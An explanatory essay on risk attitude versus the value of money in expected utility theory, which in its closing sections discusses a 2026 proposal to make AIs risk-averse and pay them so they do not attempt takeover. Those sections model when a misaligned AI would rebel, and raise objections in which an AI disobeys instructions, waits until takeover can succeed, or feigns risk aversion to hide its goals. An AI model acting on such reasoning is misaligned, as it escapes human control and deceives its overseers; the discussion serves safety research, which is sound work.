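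Friedman and Savage took the utility function to describe only choices under risk. Friedman wanted to call it a "choice-generating function" so that nobody would confuse it with the satisfaction that money brings. On this reading, we can infer from the square-root agent's utilities that it prefers a sure $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing, but not that its second $100 is worth less to it than its first.

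On Friedman and Savage's reading, an attitude toward gambles cannot be inferred from the value of sure amounts. Economists commonly make this inference when they argue that a firm that maximises profit must be risk-neutral because every dollar of profit counts the same.

In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari complained that expected utility theory ties an agent's attitude to risk to its attitude to wealth, although he considered them "horses of different colors". In his theory, the value of money is linear and the agent's attitude to risk appears in how it weights probabilities. Attitude to risk can also appear this way in Buchak's theory.

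Others tried to separate the two attitudes without giving up expected utility. In 1982, the decision analysts James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed measuring value first. Suppose a woman says that going from $0 to $40 matters as much to her as going from $40 to $100. If $0 has a value of 0 and $100 has a value of 1, then $40 has a value of 0.5 to her. If she chooses among gambles as the square-root agent does, her vNM utility for $40 on the same scale is 0.63. This is higher than 0.5, so she is risk-averse even toward value. David Bell and Howard Raiffa wrote about "intrinsic" risk aversion in 1988 and argued that a person can value each extra dollar less and still love risk. The weakness of Dyer and Sarin's method is that it relies on what people say about the sizes of differences in value, which a choice between two amounts of money does not reveal.

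### A second good as a yardstick

In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) use trade-offs instead of such reports. They imagine a second good, the yardstick, that the agent can trade for money. Write (m, y) for m dollars and y units of the yardstick. The agent ranks sure pairs by

f(m) + y,

where f(m) is the number of yardstick units that are worth as much to the agent as m dollars. If $100 is worth 10 units and $400 is worth 20, the agent values the first $100 as much as the next $300. We can find this out without offering any gambles.

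Next, the agent chooses among gambles on these pairs, and its preferences satisfy the vNM axioms. It therefore has a vNM utility function u(m, y). Because u must rank sure pairs in the same order as f(m) + y, it is an increasing transformation of that sum:

u(m, y) = g(f(m) + y).

So far, g could be any increasing function. The remaining assumption, yardstick neutrality, is that the agent ranks gambles on money the same way however much of the yardstick it has. Otherwise the yardstick would change the attitude we want to measure. This assumption rules out, for example, f(m) = m with g as the square root, because the agent would then value a coin toss for $100 or nothing at $25 with none of the yardstick, but at $45.71 with 100 units.

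Under neutrality, g(f(m) + y) and g(f(m)) rank all gambles on money alike, so one is a rescaling of the other. For all x and y,

g(x + y) = A(y)·g(x) + B(y), where A(y) is positive.

If g is smooth, we can differentiate both sides once and then again with respect to x. The factor A(y) multiplies both g′(x) and g″(x), so it cancels from the ratio −g″/g′, which must be the same at x + y as at x. Since y can be any number, this ratio is a constant, α. Apart from rescalings, the only functions with this property are

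g(x) = x if α = 0, and g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α otherwise.

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Setting y to zero gives the agent's utility function for money, u(m) = g(f(m)), and differentiating it twice gives

α_u(m) = α·f′(m) + α_f(m),

where α_u and α_f are the Arrow–Pratt coefficients of u and f. The last term comes from the diminishing value of money. The first comes from the agent's attitude to "pure risk", α, multiplied by the value of an extra dollar in yardstick units, because that value is what the agent has at stake.

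### Four agents with the same coefficient

The table applies the formula to four agents at m = 100.

| Value of money, f(m) | Pure risk, α | α·f′(100) | α_f(100) | α_u(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| √m | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| m²/100 | 0.0075 | 0.015 | −0.010 | 0.005 |
| ln(1 + √m) | −1 | −0.0045 | 0.0095 | 0.005 |

All four agents respond to small gambles around $100 in almost the same way. The first values every dollar equally but dislikes risk. The second, our square-root agent, values each extra dollar less than the last and is neutral toward pure risk. The third values each extra dollar more than the last, but its strong dislike of risk outweighs this. The fourth likes risk, but the value it places on each extra dollar falls so quickly that it still turns gambles down.

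Gambles around other amounts distinguish the first and third agents from the other two. At $400, the first agent's coefficient is still 0.005 and the third's is 0.0575, while the other two agents' coefficients have fallen to 0.00125.

The second and fourth agents make the same choices between gambles on money, because g(f(m)) is √m for both, so we need the yardstick to tell them apart. The first $100 and the next $300 are worth 10 units each to the second agent, but about 2.40 and 0.65 units to the fourth. Gambles on units of the yardstick also distinguish them, since the second agent values an even chance of 2 units or none at 1 unit, and the fourth values it at about 1.43. So if a suitable yardstick exists, the two attitudes can vary separately under expected utility theory, contrary to what Yaari thought.

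The separation also affects choices about time. Suppose a prize is worth 100 units now and loses a fifth of its remaining value for each year of delay. After two years it is worth 64 units. If it is equally likely to arrive after one year or three, it is worth (80 + 51.2)/2 = 65.6 units on average, so an agent with α = 0 prefers the uncertain date. Alaoui and Penta consider this preference implausible and contrary to experiments. An agent with α = 0.02 values the uncertain date at about 63.6 units, so it prefers the certain date, although it ranks sure dates just as the first agent does.

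### How much depends on the yardstick?

Alaoui and Penta present the yardstick as a thought experiment, and accept that someone who finds the idea of marginal utility confused could dismiss the yardstick. Any vNM utility function for money fits their scheme with α = 0, because we can set f equal to u. If an agent never deals with a good of the right kind, its choices therefore give no reason to reject Friedman and Savage's view.

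We can sometimes infer the sign of α from u alone. When α is positive, g cannot rise above 1/α, so u has an upper limit. The square-root agent's utility has no upper limit, so its α cannot be positive. Bernoulli's logarithm has no upper or lower limit, so α must be zero. But nobody can observe choices about unlimited amounts of money. If an agent's utility follows √m only up to a million dollars, its α could be positive.

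For a firm, Alaoui and Penta use dollars as the yardstick. A firm that maximises profit has a linear f but can have any α, so it may buy insurance. Neutrality then requires that the firm's attitude to gambles not depend on how many dollars it already has, which seems unlikely for a firm close to bankruptcy. The square-root agent doesn't meet this requirement if its function applies to total wealth, because it becomes less risk-averse as it gets richer.

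For people, Alaoui and Penta look for a real good that can stand in for the yardstick. Such a good must pass two tests:

- Adding the same amount of it to two sure options does not change which the agent prefers.
- The amount of it that the agent has does not affect how the agent ranks gambles on money.

One suggested candidate is the share of a large group of strangers who each receive a token. If the good is a suitable substitute for the yardstick, the agent's choices reveal the shape of f and the sign of α. The size of α depends on the units in which we measure the good.

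They also argue that all goods that pass these tests will give f the same shape, provided that at least one suitable substitute exists. This requires a further condition. Suppose an agent has m dollars, a units of good A and b units of good B, and its vNM utility is

−e^(−b) × (1 + e^(−0.005(m + a))).

Both goods pass the test. If b is fixed, the agent ranks sure bundles by m + a, and if a is fixed, it ranks them by b plus a function of m. Changing a or b only rescales the agent's utility for money.

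If we use good A as the yardstick, f(m) = m, and the agent's whole coefficient of 0.005 comes from pure risk. If we use good B, with a = 0, f(m) = −ln(1 + e^(−0.005m)). At $100, pure risk then accounts for only 0.0019 of the coefficient and the diminishing value of money for 0.0031. The two yardsticks can give different results because this agent, if it starts with nothing, would never give up more than 0.69 units of good B for any amount of money and good A. If the value of money and good A had no upper or lower limit in units of good B, the results would have to be the same.

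### Aumann's definition of risk aversion

Aumann begins with someone who prefers an office at 40°F to an even chance of 30°F or 60°F. Her choice is below the gamble's average of 45°F, but this hardly shows that she is risk-averse, because the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary. Aumann therefore looks for definitions that use only the agent's preference order.

One of them, which he takes from earlier work by the economist Scott Richard, concerns hedging. A coin toss decides whether an agent gets $0 or $100 in each of two years. In the hedged gamble, it gets $100 in one year and nothing in the other, whichever way the coin lands. In the extreme gamble, it gets $100 in both years or nothing in either. Each year's chances are the same in both gambles. An agent is risk-averse if it prefers the hedged gamble whatever the amounts.

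The agents in the table all rank sure pairs by √a + √b, where a is this year's amount and b is next year's.

| vNM utility | Hedged gamble | Extreme gamble | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| √a + √b | 10 | 10 | neutral |
| (√a + √b)² | 100 | 200 | seeking |
| square root of (√a + √b) | 3.16 | 2.24 | averse |

This differs from an attitude toward dollars. The agent in the top row is risk-averse toward each year's dollars. The agent in the middle row is risk-seeking under Aumann's definition, but if it is sure to get nothing next year, its utility equals a, so it is risk-neutral toward this year's dollars.

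The numerical form of the definition uses Debreu's additive scale, which we earlier built from choices among sure pairs. Aumann shows that an agent is risk-averse in this sense exactly when its vNM utility is a concave function of that scale. The curvature of utility for money then has two parts: the curvature of the scale with respect to money, which represents diminishing marginal utility, and the curvature of utility with respect to the scale, which he argues represents risk aversion. Whether an agent counts as risk-averse doesn't depend on how we divide up the outcomes, as long as preferences about each part don't depend on the others, so an agent can't be risk-averse when it hedges between this year and next year but risk-seeking when it hedges between work and pleasure.

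In his other definition, an agent faces a new gamble every year and always takes its certainty equivalent instead. The agent is risk-averse if this policy is certain to leave it worse off in the end, by its own ranking of sure outcomes. Suppose the value of a sequence of payments is the sum of their square roots, and the agent's utility has a constant coefficient of 0.1 with respect to that value. Each year it is indifferent between a fair coin toss for $100 and a sure $14.43, which adds 3.80 to the total value. The tosses add 5 a year on average, so with probability one the total from the sure payments eventually falls below the total from the tosses and stays below it.

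Aumann's scale works without a special good and allows attitudes to risk that are not constant. But it requires preferences to be additive, and he accepts that additivity is only an approximation, since eating Chinese food today may affect what someone wants to eat tomorrow.

A follower of Bernoulli can also question whether √a + √b is the right scale of value. Perhaps the agent in the bottom row prefers to hedge because a second good year adds less to its life than the first. The real measure of value would then be the square root of √a + √b, which ranks the sure pairs in the same order as √a + √b does, and the agent would be risk-neutral toward value. The economists Larry Epstein and Stephen Tanny called the preference for hedging "correlation aversion", a name compatible with this explanation.

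### Is vNM utility a measure of welfare?

Economists often use vNM utility to measure how well off people are. Dietrich (2026) argues in *Welfare vs. Utility* that this mixes up a person's welfare with her attitude to risk in welfare. Bell and Raiffa and, more recently, Pietro Cibinel have also defended distinguishing the two, while Harsanyi and Broome identify welfare with vNM utility.

Dietrich tries to recover welfare from choices among gambles. His main assumption is that the attitude to risk in welfare is constant. For example, if an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as a sure 1.4, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as a sure 2.4. This assumption leads to the same exponential functions as the yardstick.

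Dietrich finds this more plausible than a constant attitude to risk in dollars. Suppose that an equal chance of having $0 or $10,000 is as good for someone as having $2,000 for certain. An equal chance of having $100,000 or $110,000 need not be as good for her as having $102,000 for certain, because much less of her welfare is at stake.

He also assumes that every level of welfare, however high or low, occurs in some possible situation. Once a convention sets the zero and unit of the welfare scale, this is enough to determine welfare from the agent's ranking of gambles, provided that the agent's vNM utility is unbounded above or below.

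Under the assumption about possible levels of welfare, any agent with constant relative risk aversion over positive amounts of wealth has logarithmic welfare, whatever its degree of risk aversion. The linear agent and the square-root agent both belong to this family, so if the reference point is $100, both have a welfare of 100·ln(x/100) at x dollars. The linear agent must then have quickly diminishing marginal welfare and a liking for risk that exactly offsets it.

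But if we count debts of any size as possible, and the linear agent is risk-neutral toward those too, its utility has no limit in either direction. Its welfare then becomes linear and it becomes neutral to risk in welfare, even though its choices among positive amounts have not changed. Dietrich acknowledges that other assumptions would give other measures of welfare.

### Adding up people's utilities

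The distinction matters when we compare benefits to different people. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that he took to support utilitarianism, the view that one state of affairs is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. According to Mongin and Pivato (2016), he claimed to have given the doctrine of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick a modern foundation in preferences. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions:

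- The ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person satisfies the vNM axioms.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. This is the Pareto condition.

Under these conditions, the overall ranking maximises the expected sum of people's vNM utilities, suitably rescaled. The proof uses the Pareto condition, which implies that overall expected utility depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. Mixing two gambles in equal proportions averages each person's expected utility across the two gambles, and it averages overall expected utility in the same way. Overall utility must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and rescaling those utilities absorbs the weights.

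Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown that vNM utility is the same quantity as well-being. Suppose Ann and Ben both choose among gambles as the square-root agent does, and we give them equal weight.

| Policy | Sum of vNM utilities | Sum of welfare, if welfare is linear in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $40 each | 12.65 | 80 |
| $100 for one, nothing for the other | 10 | 100 |

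If Ann and Ben turn down gambles because extra money is worth less to them, a utilitarian should give them $40 each. But if they turn them down because they dislike risk, and every dollar adds the same welfare, the second policy produces more well-being. Neither policy involves any risk, so their dislike of it seems irrelevant to the choice.

When people are averse to risk in welfare, their vNM utility is a concave function of welfare. Adding up these utilities gives extra weight to people who are worse off, as prioritarianism recommends. Dietrich concludes that Harsanyi's theorem then supports prioritarianism. He notes that Cibinel defends a similar view, in which the extra weight depends on people's own attitudes to risk.

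#### What a classical utilitarian has to give up

Sen complained in 1986 that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" for the utilitarian to add up. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), who quote him, supply one by assuming an observer who already ranks riskless alternatives by the sum of people's utilities in Bentham and Edgeworth's sense, which had nothing to do with risk.

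If this observer also accepts Harsanyi's conditions, she ranks sure alternatives both by the sum of welfare and by the sum of vNM utilities. We saw earlier that additive scales are unique up to rescaling when the parts can vary independently and without gaps. If people's situations can vary in this way, each person's vNM utility must be a rescaling of that person's welfare. So a classical utilitarian who believes people are averse to risk in welfare must give up one of the conditions.

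Suppose again that Ann and Ben's welfare is linear in dollars. If the observer ranked gambles by expected total welfare, she would prefer a coin toss that gives both of them $100 or both nothing to a sure $40 each, because the toss has an expected total of 100 and the sure option has a total of 80. But Ann and Ben would both prefer the sure $40, so her ranking violates the Pareto condition.

Alternatively, she could add up their certainty equivalents. This respects the Pareto condition but violates independence. She would consider $100 for Ann as good as $100 for Ben, since the total is $100 in each case. But if a coin toss decides who gets the money, the gamble is worth only $25 to each of them and the total is $50, so she would consider the toss much worse than either of its outcomes.

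Dietrich proposes that society should rank alternatives with no risk by total welfare and adopt the average of its members' attitudes to risk. The resulting social preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, so they must sometimes violate the Pareto condition unless people are risk-neutral about welfare.

#### Is the dispute about words?

In a passage that Greaves quotes, Sen calls vNM utilities "V-values" and says "there is no obligation to talk about V-values only" when discussing welfare. Harsanyi replied that if we already evaluate policies by adding up these numbers, refusing to call them welfare is only camouflage.

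Greaves defends Harsanyi with an example about cubic packages. Someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a door twice as wide. The question has no definite answer until we decide whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume.

She argues, tentatively, that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. Utilitarians could say which lives were better for the people living them, but their use of the word did not settle how much better. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise using vNM utility, just as physicists had to decide which of two quantities to call "mass" after relativity. She accepts that if the word already had a definite meaning that did not match vNM utility, Harsanyi's conditions would show utilitarianism to be false.

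If we accept Harsanyi's conditions and give Ann and Ben equal weight, $40 each is better than $100 for one of them, whether we call the reason utilitarian or prioritarian. Anyone who prefers the $100 policy has to reject the Pareto condition or one of the vNM axioms, and needs an argument for doing so that does not depend on the meaning of "well-being".

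## How do an agent's surroundings change the risk attitude it shows?

An agent's choices among gambles depend on what it can do if it loses, what other risks it faces and what it can get with its winnings. Its effective risk attitude is the attitude to risk that its choices show in a given environment. This can differ from its attitude to risk over the things it values for their own sake.

### Having something to fall back on

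Suppose the square-root agent can exchange whatever it wins for $25, and can decide after seeing the result. A coin toss for $100 or nothing now leaves it with either $100 or $25, so the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, the same as a sure $56.25. The agent is still risk-averse toward the money it ends up with, because it would accept $56.25 in place of a gamble that leaves it with $62.50 on average. But the exchange has raised its certainty equivalent for the toss from $25 to $56.25, which is more than the toss's expected value of $50, so someone who did not know about the exchange would think the agent was risk-seeking.

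Economists call the $25 an outside option. *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) gives many everyday examples. A firm whose project fails can declare bankruptcy, a worker who dislikes her occupation can retrain, and a household in a disaster-prone region may expect a government bailout. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that limited liability encourages people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

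In the model of Curello and colleagues, the outside option may be random or absent. The agent sees its value before deciding whether to use it. Let v(x) be the agent's "true" utility for x dollars, and let F(x) be the probability that the outside option is worth no more than x dollars. The agent's effective utility for a prize is the expected utility of the better of the prize and the outside option.

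Suppose we raise a prize of x dollars slightly. The agent benefits only if it keeps the prize, which happens with probability F(x), so the slope of its effective utility is v′(x) × F(x). Since F(x) never falls as x rises, larger prizes gain importance relative to smaller ones, and the effective utility curve bends upwards compared with the true one. If v and F are smooth, the agent's effective coefficient of absolute risk aversion is its true coefficient minus F′(x)/F(x). This ratio is never negative, so an outside option never makes the agent more risk-averse.

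The table applies this to the square-root agent, for prizes of up to $100. Its effective utility appears in rescaled form.

| Outside option | Effective utility | Certainty equivalent of the toss |
|---|---|---|
| None | √x | $25 |
| $25 for certain | the larger of √x and 5 | $56.25 |
| Random, with a square root equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 | x | $50 |
| Random, equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100 | x^1.5 | $63 |

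In the third row, the outside option is worth no more than x dollars with probability √x/10. Multiplying this by the slope of √x, which is 1/(2√x), gives 1/20 for every prize. The square-root agent therefore ranks gambles on these prizes exactly as the linear agent would without an outside option.

A better outside option can make an agent more cautious. Suppose the square-root agent faces a toss for $49 or nothing, and has an outside option that is available only half the time. If the option is worth $25, the toss has a certainty equivalent of $20.25. If it is worth $49, the certainty equivalent falls to $12.25, the same as with no outside option. This is because the agent can take $49 whenever the option is available, whatever it chose earlier, so its choice matters only when the option is unavailable. Curello and colleagues prove that an improvement in the outside option reduces risk aversion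 on all gambles only if it passes a stricter test. For every amount, the new option must still be at least as good as the old one when we consider only the cases in which each is worth no more than that amount.

### What an observer can infer

An agent with an outside option still satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as long as the option's value does not depend on the gambles the agent chooses among. Tests of these axioms, such as Allais's, will therefore not reveal that the option exists.

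Curello and colleagues also prove a converse. Given any two utility functions, one less risk-averse than the other, an agent whose true utility is the more risk-averse function will choose as if it had the less risk-averse one, provided it has a suitable outside option. The proof needs mild conditions, including an upper limit on both functions. An observer who doesn't know the agent's outside option therefore learns only a lower bound on its true risk aversion. If the agent's effective coefficient is 0.005 at every amount, its true coefficient could be 0.005 or any higher number. It would be 0.005 with no outside option, and 0.02 with one for which F′/F is 0.015. Similarly, an agent that looks risk-neutral may be risk-averse, but cannot be risk-seeking.

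This bound may fail if other circumstances affect the agent's choices. Suppose the linear agent must hand over any winnings above $60. It then values the toss for $100 at $30, and an observer who didn't know the rule would wrongly conclude that the agent is truly risk-averse. Curello and colleagues consider every change to the environment that replaces each prize with a lottery depending only on that prize. Adding an outside option is the only such change that reduces risk aversion whatever the agent's utility function.

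### Other risks the agent already faces

Background risk is uncertainty about something other than the gambles on offer, such as a household's future income. Unlike an outside option, it can change an agent's risk attitude in either direction. Curello and colleagues draw this conclusion from work by Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2020) and by Mu and co-authors (2024). Background risk may reverse an agent's preference between two gambles, depending on the details of the gambles and of that risk.

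If the square-root agent already has $100, the toss for $100 or nothing is worth $45.71 to it. If it instead has an even chance of having $0 or $200, the toss is worth only $30.71, although its average wealth is the same. The value falls because the agent might turn out to be poor, which would make it much more averse to risk.

We can get the opposite result with the agent we met earlier, which gets one unit of utility per dollar up to $100 and half a unit per dollar after that. We offer it an even chance of losing $20 or winning $30. If it has exactly $100, a loss takes away 20 units and a win adds only 15, so it refuses. If it instead has an even chance of owning $50 or $150, its wealth stays on the same side of $100 whether it wins or loses the bet. The bet then adds an average of 5 units in the poorer case and 2.5 in the richer case, so the agent accepts.

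The effect varies because an agent with background risk averages its utility over all the amounts it might own. Its effective coefficient of risk aversion is an average of its coefficients at those levels of wealth, each weighted by the probability of that level times the utility of an extra dollar there. Background risk therefore makes the agent more cautious if it adds weight where the utility curve bends sharply, and bolder if it moves weight away from a bend.

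Agents with constant absolute risk aversion are an exception. Apart from rescaling, a risk-averse agent of this kind has the utility function −e^(−αw), where w is its total wealth and α is its coefficient of absolute risk aversion. If it gains x dollars and its background wealth is a random amount Z, independent of x, its expected utility is −e^(−αx) times the average of e^(−αZ). That average is the same positive number for every gamble, so it does not affect the agent's choices.

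### Small bets and large ones

When a utility function applies to total wealth, an agent's response to small bets limits how it can respond to large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem, published in 2000, describes this limit. In one of his examples, a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. If she maximises expected utility and is never risk-seeking, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large.

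We can check this by dividing her wealth into blocks of $110. Because she refuses the small bet, the next $110 would add less utility than her last $100. Her utility per dollar in the block just above her present wealth is therefore at most 10/11 of what it is just below. Since she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, and her utility per dollar never rises as she gets richer, each block is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before it. Suppose the last block of her present wealth is worth 110 units:

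- The next block is worth at most 100 units, the one after it at most 90.9, and so on. All possible gains together are worth at most 1,100 units.
- If she loses money, the first block costs her 110 units, the next at least 121, and so on. Nine blocks, or $990, cost her at least 1,493 units.

Losing $1,000 therefore costs her more utility than any gain could add.

The result doesn't depend on which bets she would accept at extreme levels of wealth. Suppose we know only that she would refuse the small bet at any wealth from $1,000 below her present level to $11,000 above it. The same calculation shows that she would turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $5 million.

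Hardly anyone would refuse such an offer, but many people refuse small bets, so the curvature of their utility for total wealth cannot be why they refuse them. Rabin suggested loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If we fit a curve to someone's small bets and assume that it describes her utility for wealth, we will predict her large decisions badly.

### Resources valued for what they buy

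Money is usually a means to something else, and what it can buy depends on the environment. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and ranks gambles by the expected number of paperclips. If each dollar buys one paperclip, the agent is also risk-neutral toward dollars. If w dollars buy only √w paperclips, perhaps because wire gets more expensive as it buys more, the agent chooses among gambles on dollars exactly as the square-root agent does.

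If w dollars buy p(w) paperclips and the agent's utility for p paperclips is U(p), its effective utility for w dollars is U(p(w)). The table shows how different attitudes to paperclips can produce the same attitude to money.

| Utility of p paperclips | Paperclips from w dollars | Effective utility of w dollars | Certainty equivalent of the toss for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | w | w | $50 |
| p | √w | √w | $25 |
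| p² | √w | w | $50 |
| √p | w² | w | $50 |

An agent that is risk-neutral toward dollars may be risk-neutral, risk-seeking or risk-averse toward paperclips. To tell which, we need to know how the agent expects to turn dollars into paperclips.

Money may not convert smoothly into paperclips. If the cheapest paperclip machine costs $80 and the agent has no other way to make paperclips, a sure $79 is useless to it, so it prefers the toss for $100, even if it is strongly risk-averse toward paperclips. If someone then started selling paperclips individually, the agent's attitude to money would change although its goal stayed the same.

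### Paying an AI not to rebel

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill use this connection between resources and goals in an AI safety proposal, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). An AI that ends up with goals its developers did not intend might try to escape human control and take over. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money on their own goals, subject to some checks, so that they have something to lose by rebelling.

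How much an AI must be offered not to attempt a takeover depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose the AI wants paperclips, is risk-neutral toward them and can make them in proportion to the resources it has. It believes that a takeover has a 50% chance of giving it the whole universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. Even a guaranteed offer would have to exceed half the universe. An offer that large would give away vast resources and be dangerous, and the AI might not believe it.

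Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend training AIs to be risk-averse in resources. Their main example is an AI with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. This is the exponential function from above, rescaled so that $0 has a utility of 0. Utility never reaches 1, however rich the AI becomes. At $100 it is already 0.63, and at $500 it is 0.993.

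Suppose the AI expects cooperation to bring a 51% chance of receiving x dollars and nothing otherwise. Rebellion has an expected utility of at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, even if success would bring an unlimited fortune. Cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is more than 0.5 if e^(−0.01x) is less than 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. A payment of $394 is enough because it already gives the AI 98% of the utility it could ever have, so the extra percentage point in the chance of payment outweighs the larger fortune it could gain by rebelling.

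The next table shows how large the payment must be at other levels of trust, if the AI still gives rebellion a 50% chance of success.

| Chance that people pay as promised | Payment must exceed, for the risk-averse AI | Payment must exceed, for a risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $69 | 50% of the universe |
| 90% | $81 | 56% of the universe |
| 60% | $179 | 83% of the universe |
| 51% | $393 | 98% of the universe |
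| 50% | no payment is certain to be enough | 100% of the universe |

An AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year values $394 as much as a continuing wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more than the minimum, partly in case developers misjudge the AI's risk aversion or its trust in them.

Like the person in Rabin's example, this AI refuses some very generous bets. It would rather have a sure $70 than a 50% chance of winning any sum, however large, and otherwise nothing. Thornley and MacAskill accept that such preferences seem unwise, but this caution makes small payments effective.

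One argument for giving an AI constant absolute risk aversion is that only agents with this property, including risk-neutral ones, choose the same way whatever independent background risks they face. Such an AI does not become bolder as it gets richer, and its trainers can tell whether it has made the right choice without knowing how much it already owns or expects to earn.

#### Choosing how risk-averse to make it

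Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI in the example, whose risk-aversion coefficient is 0.01, cooperates. If the coefficient were 1, it would steal, because $10 would give it almost as much utility as any larger sum.

At the other extreme, Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.000001. It is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so in gambles of that size it looks risk-neutral. But a 51% chance of about $3.94 million would still keep it from rebelling. They think this could be affordable, since it corresponds to a wage of about $1,000 a day and very capable AIs could produce much more than that.

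#### From resources to goals

Developers could instead make an AI care about points they award, which would cost them nothing. Thornley and MacAskill reject this idea because the AI might also care about paperclips and still be willing to take great risks to get them.

Thornley and MacAskill think that training with real resources is more likely to affect the AI's goals. Suppose an AI is risk-neutral toward paperclips, knows that each unit of resources makes one paperclip, and chooses whatever best serves its goals. It must then be risk-neutral toward resources. If training makes it risk-averse toward resources, at least one of its goals, its beliefs about resources, or its way of choosing must have changed. They conjecture that its goals will change, because false beliefs about resources or irrational choices would make it perform badly in the rest of its training.

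This argument is weaker if the AI expects the conversion of money into paperclips to change. Suppose it can make only √w paperclips from w dollars during training, but after a takeover it would control factories that convert dollars into paperclips linearly. It could then choose cautiously in training and still be attracted to a takeover, without any change to its goals, beliefs or rationality.

The proposal also requires the AI to lose its payment if it rebels and fails. If the AI still had $100 as an outside option after a failed attempt, rebellion would have an expected utility of about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.82. Cooperation, which offers a 51% chance of payment and nothing otherwise, could never be worth more than 0.51.

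### Objections to risk-averse AIs

Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that their proposal won't restrain an AI that is more confident of taking over than of receiving payment. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that a strong AI would take over to reduce risk, because humans might otherwise interfere with it. Thornley replies to a similar objection that a modest salary leaves the AI with little to gain by rebelling. A salary with a present value of $800 gives it a utility of 0.9997, so an AI sure of keeping that salary will rebel only if its chance of success is above 99.97%. He accepts that an AI could eventually become that powerful, but thinks people could buy a lot of useful safety work before then.

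The AI's aversion to very bad outcomes might also give it a reason to rebel. Suppose its utility increases with the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. An outcome with 2,000 more red paperclips than blue has a utility of 1 − e^20, or about −485 million. The AI would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of this catastrophe. If a successful takeover would rule out the catastrophe, rebellion might seem attractive.

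Thornley and MacAskill argue that the AI cares almost as much about making a catastrophe slightly less bad as about preventing it. Spending $394 on blue paperclips would raise the result from −2,000 to −1,606 and make the loss of utility about 51 times smaller. Suppose there is an independent 20% chance of catastrophe and the other probabilities are as before. If the AI rebels, there is a 10% chance of the full catastrophe. If it cooperates, there is a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of the milder one. Cooperating is very slightly better for the AI, so it still cooperates. This holds only if the AI receives its payment and can spend it even when catastrophe strikes. Thornley and MacAskill also warn against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising human welfare without constraints. Such an AI might disobey useful instructions, or even try to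 drive humanity extinct, to avoid a tiny risk of an even worse future.

#### Would cautious AIs be less useful?

The researcher Alex Mallen objects that important tasks, such as coordinating a slowdown in AI development or running a large company, require taking some risks with resources. Thornley replies that the AI needs to be risk-averse only about its own resources. Hedge funds design bonuses so that traders who are risk-averse about their own wealth take more risks with the fund's money.

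For the AI in the example, one such bonus pays −100 × ln(1 − 0.98y) dollars when a project earns a fraction y of a possible $1 million profit. The AI receives about $67 for half the profit and $391 for all of it. Its utility from the payment is exactly 0.98y, so if the AI is certain the developer will pay, it ranks projects by their expected profit. The payment rule cancels the curvature of the AI's utility function, as some conversions into paperclips did above.

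Mallen also worries about work that people cannot easily evaluate, such as safety research, because payment can only reward quality that people can measure. Thornley suggests promising a bonus for later, when people can judge the work. With the earlier probabilities and a discount rate of 10%, a bonus due in five years would have to be about $633. The AI must still think it is more likely to receive the bonus for good work than to gain from either a takeover or undetected bad work.

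#### Evidence from failed takeovers

In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a commenter called Ryan argues that it may be better if AIs attempt takeovers while they are still likely to fail, because a failed attempt would be strong evidence of danger. A cautious AI might instead wait until it could win. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter similarly worries about losing "warning shots".

Thornley replies that an AI might not attempt a takeover unless it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, and that people could dismiss a failed attempt as an isolated mistake. He thinks paying AIs is a safer way to get evidence. We could give an AI $1,000, let it spend the money freely and see whether it buys paperclips. Ryan doubts that this would convince people as much as a takeover attempt would, but he still tentatively prefers risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones.

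In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a commenter asks whether paying AIs to reveal bad goals would encourage them to acquire such goals. The reply is that the AI is paid first, whatever it reveals. An employer could similarly give $10 million to an employee who claims to care only about the company, and see whether she returns it.

#### From small gambles to a takeover

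Ryan thinks the most important disagreement is whether an AI that learned risk aversion in training would stay risk-averse when it had a real opportunity to take over. Developers can offer an AI gambles on a few dollars or perhaps $100,000, but they cannot safely offer it a real chance of takeover. An AI with hidden goals might also pretend to be risk-averse until it had that chance.

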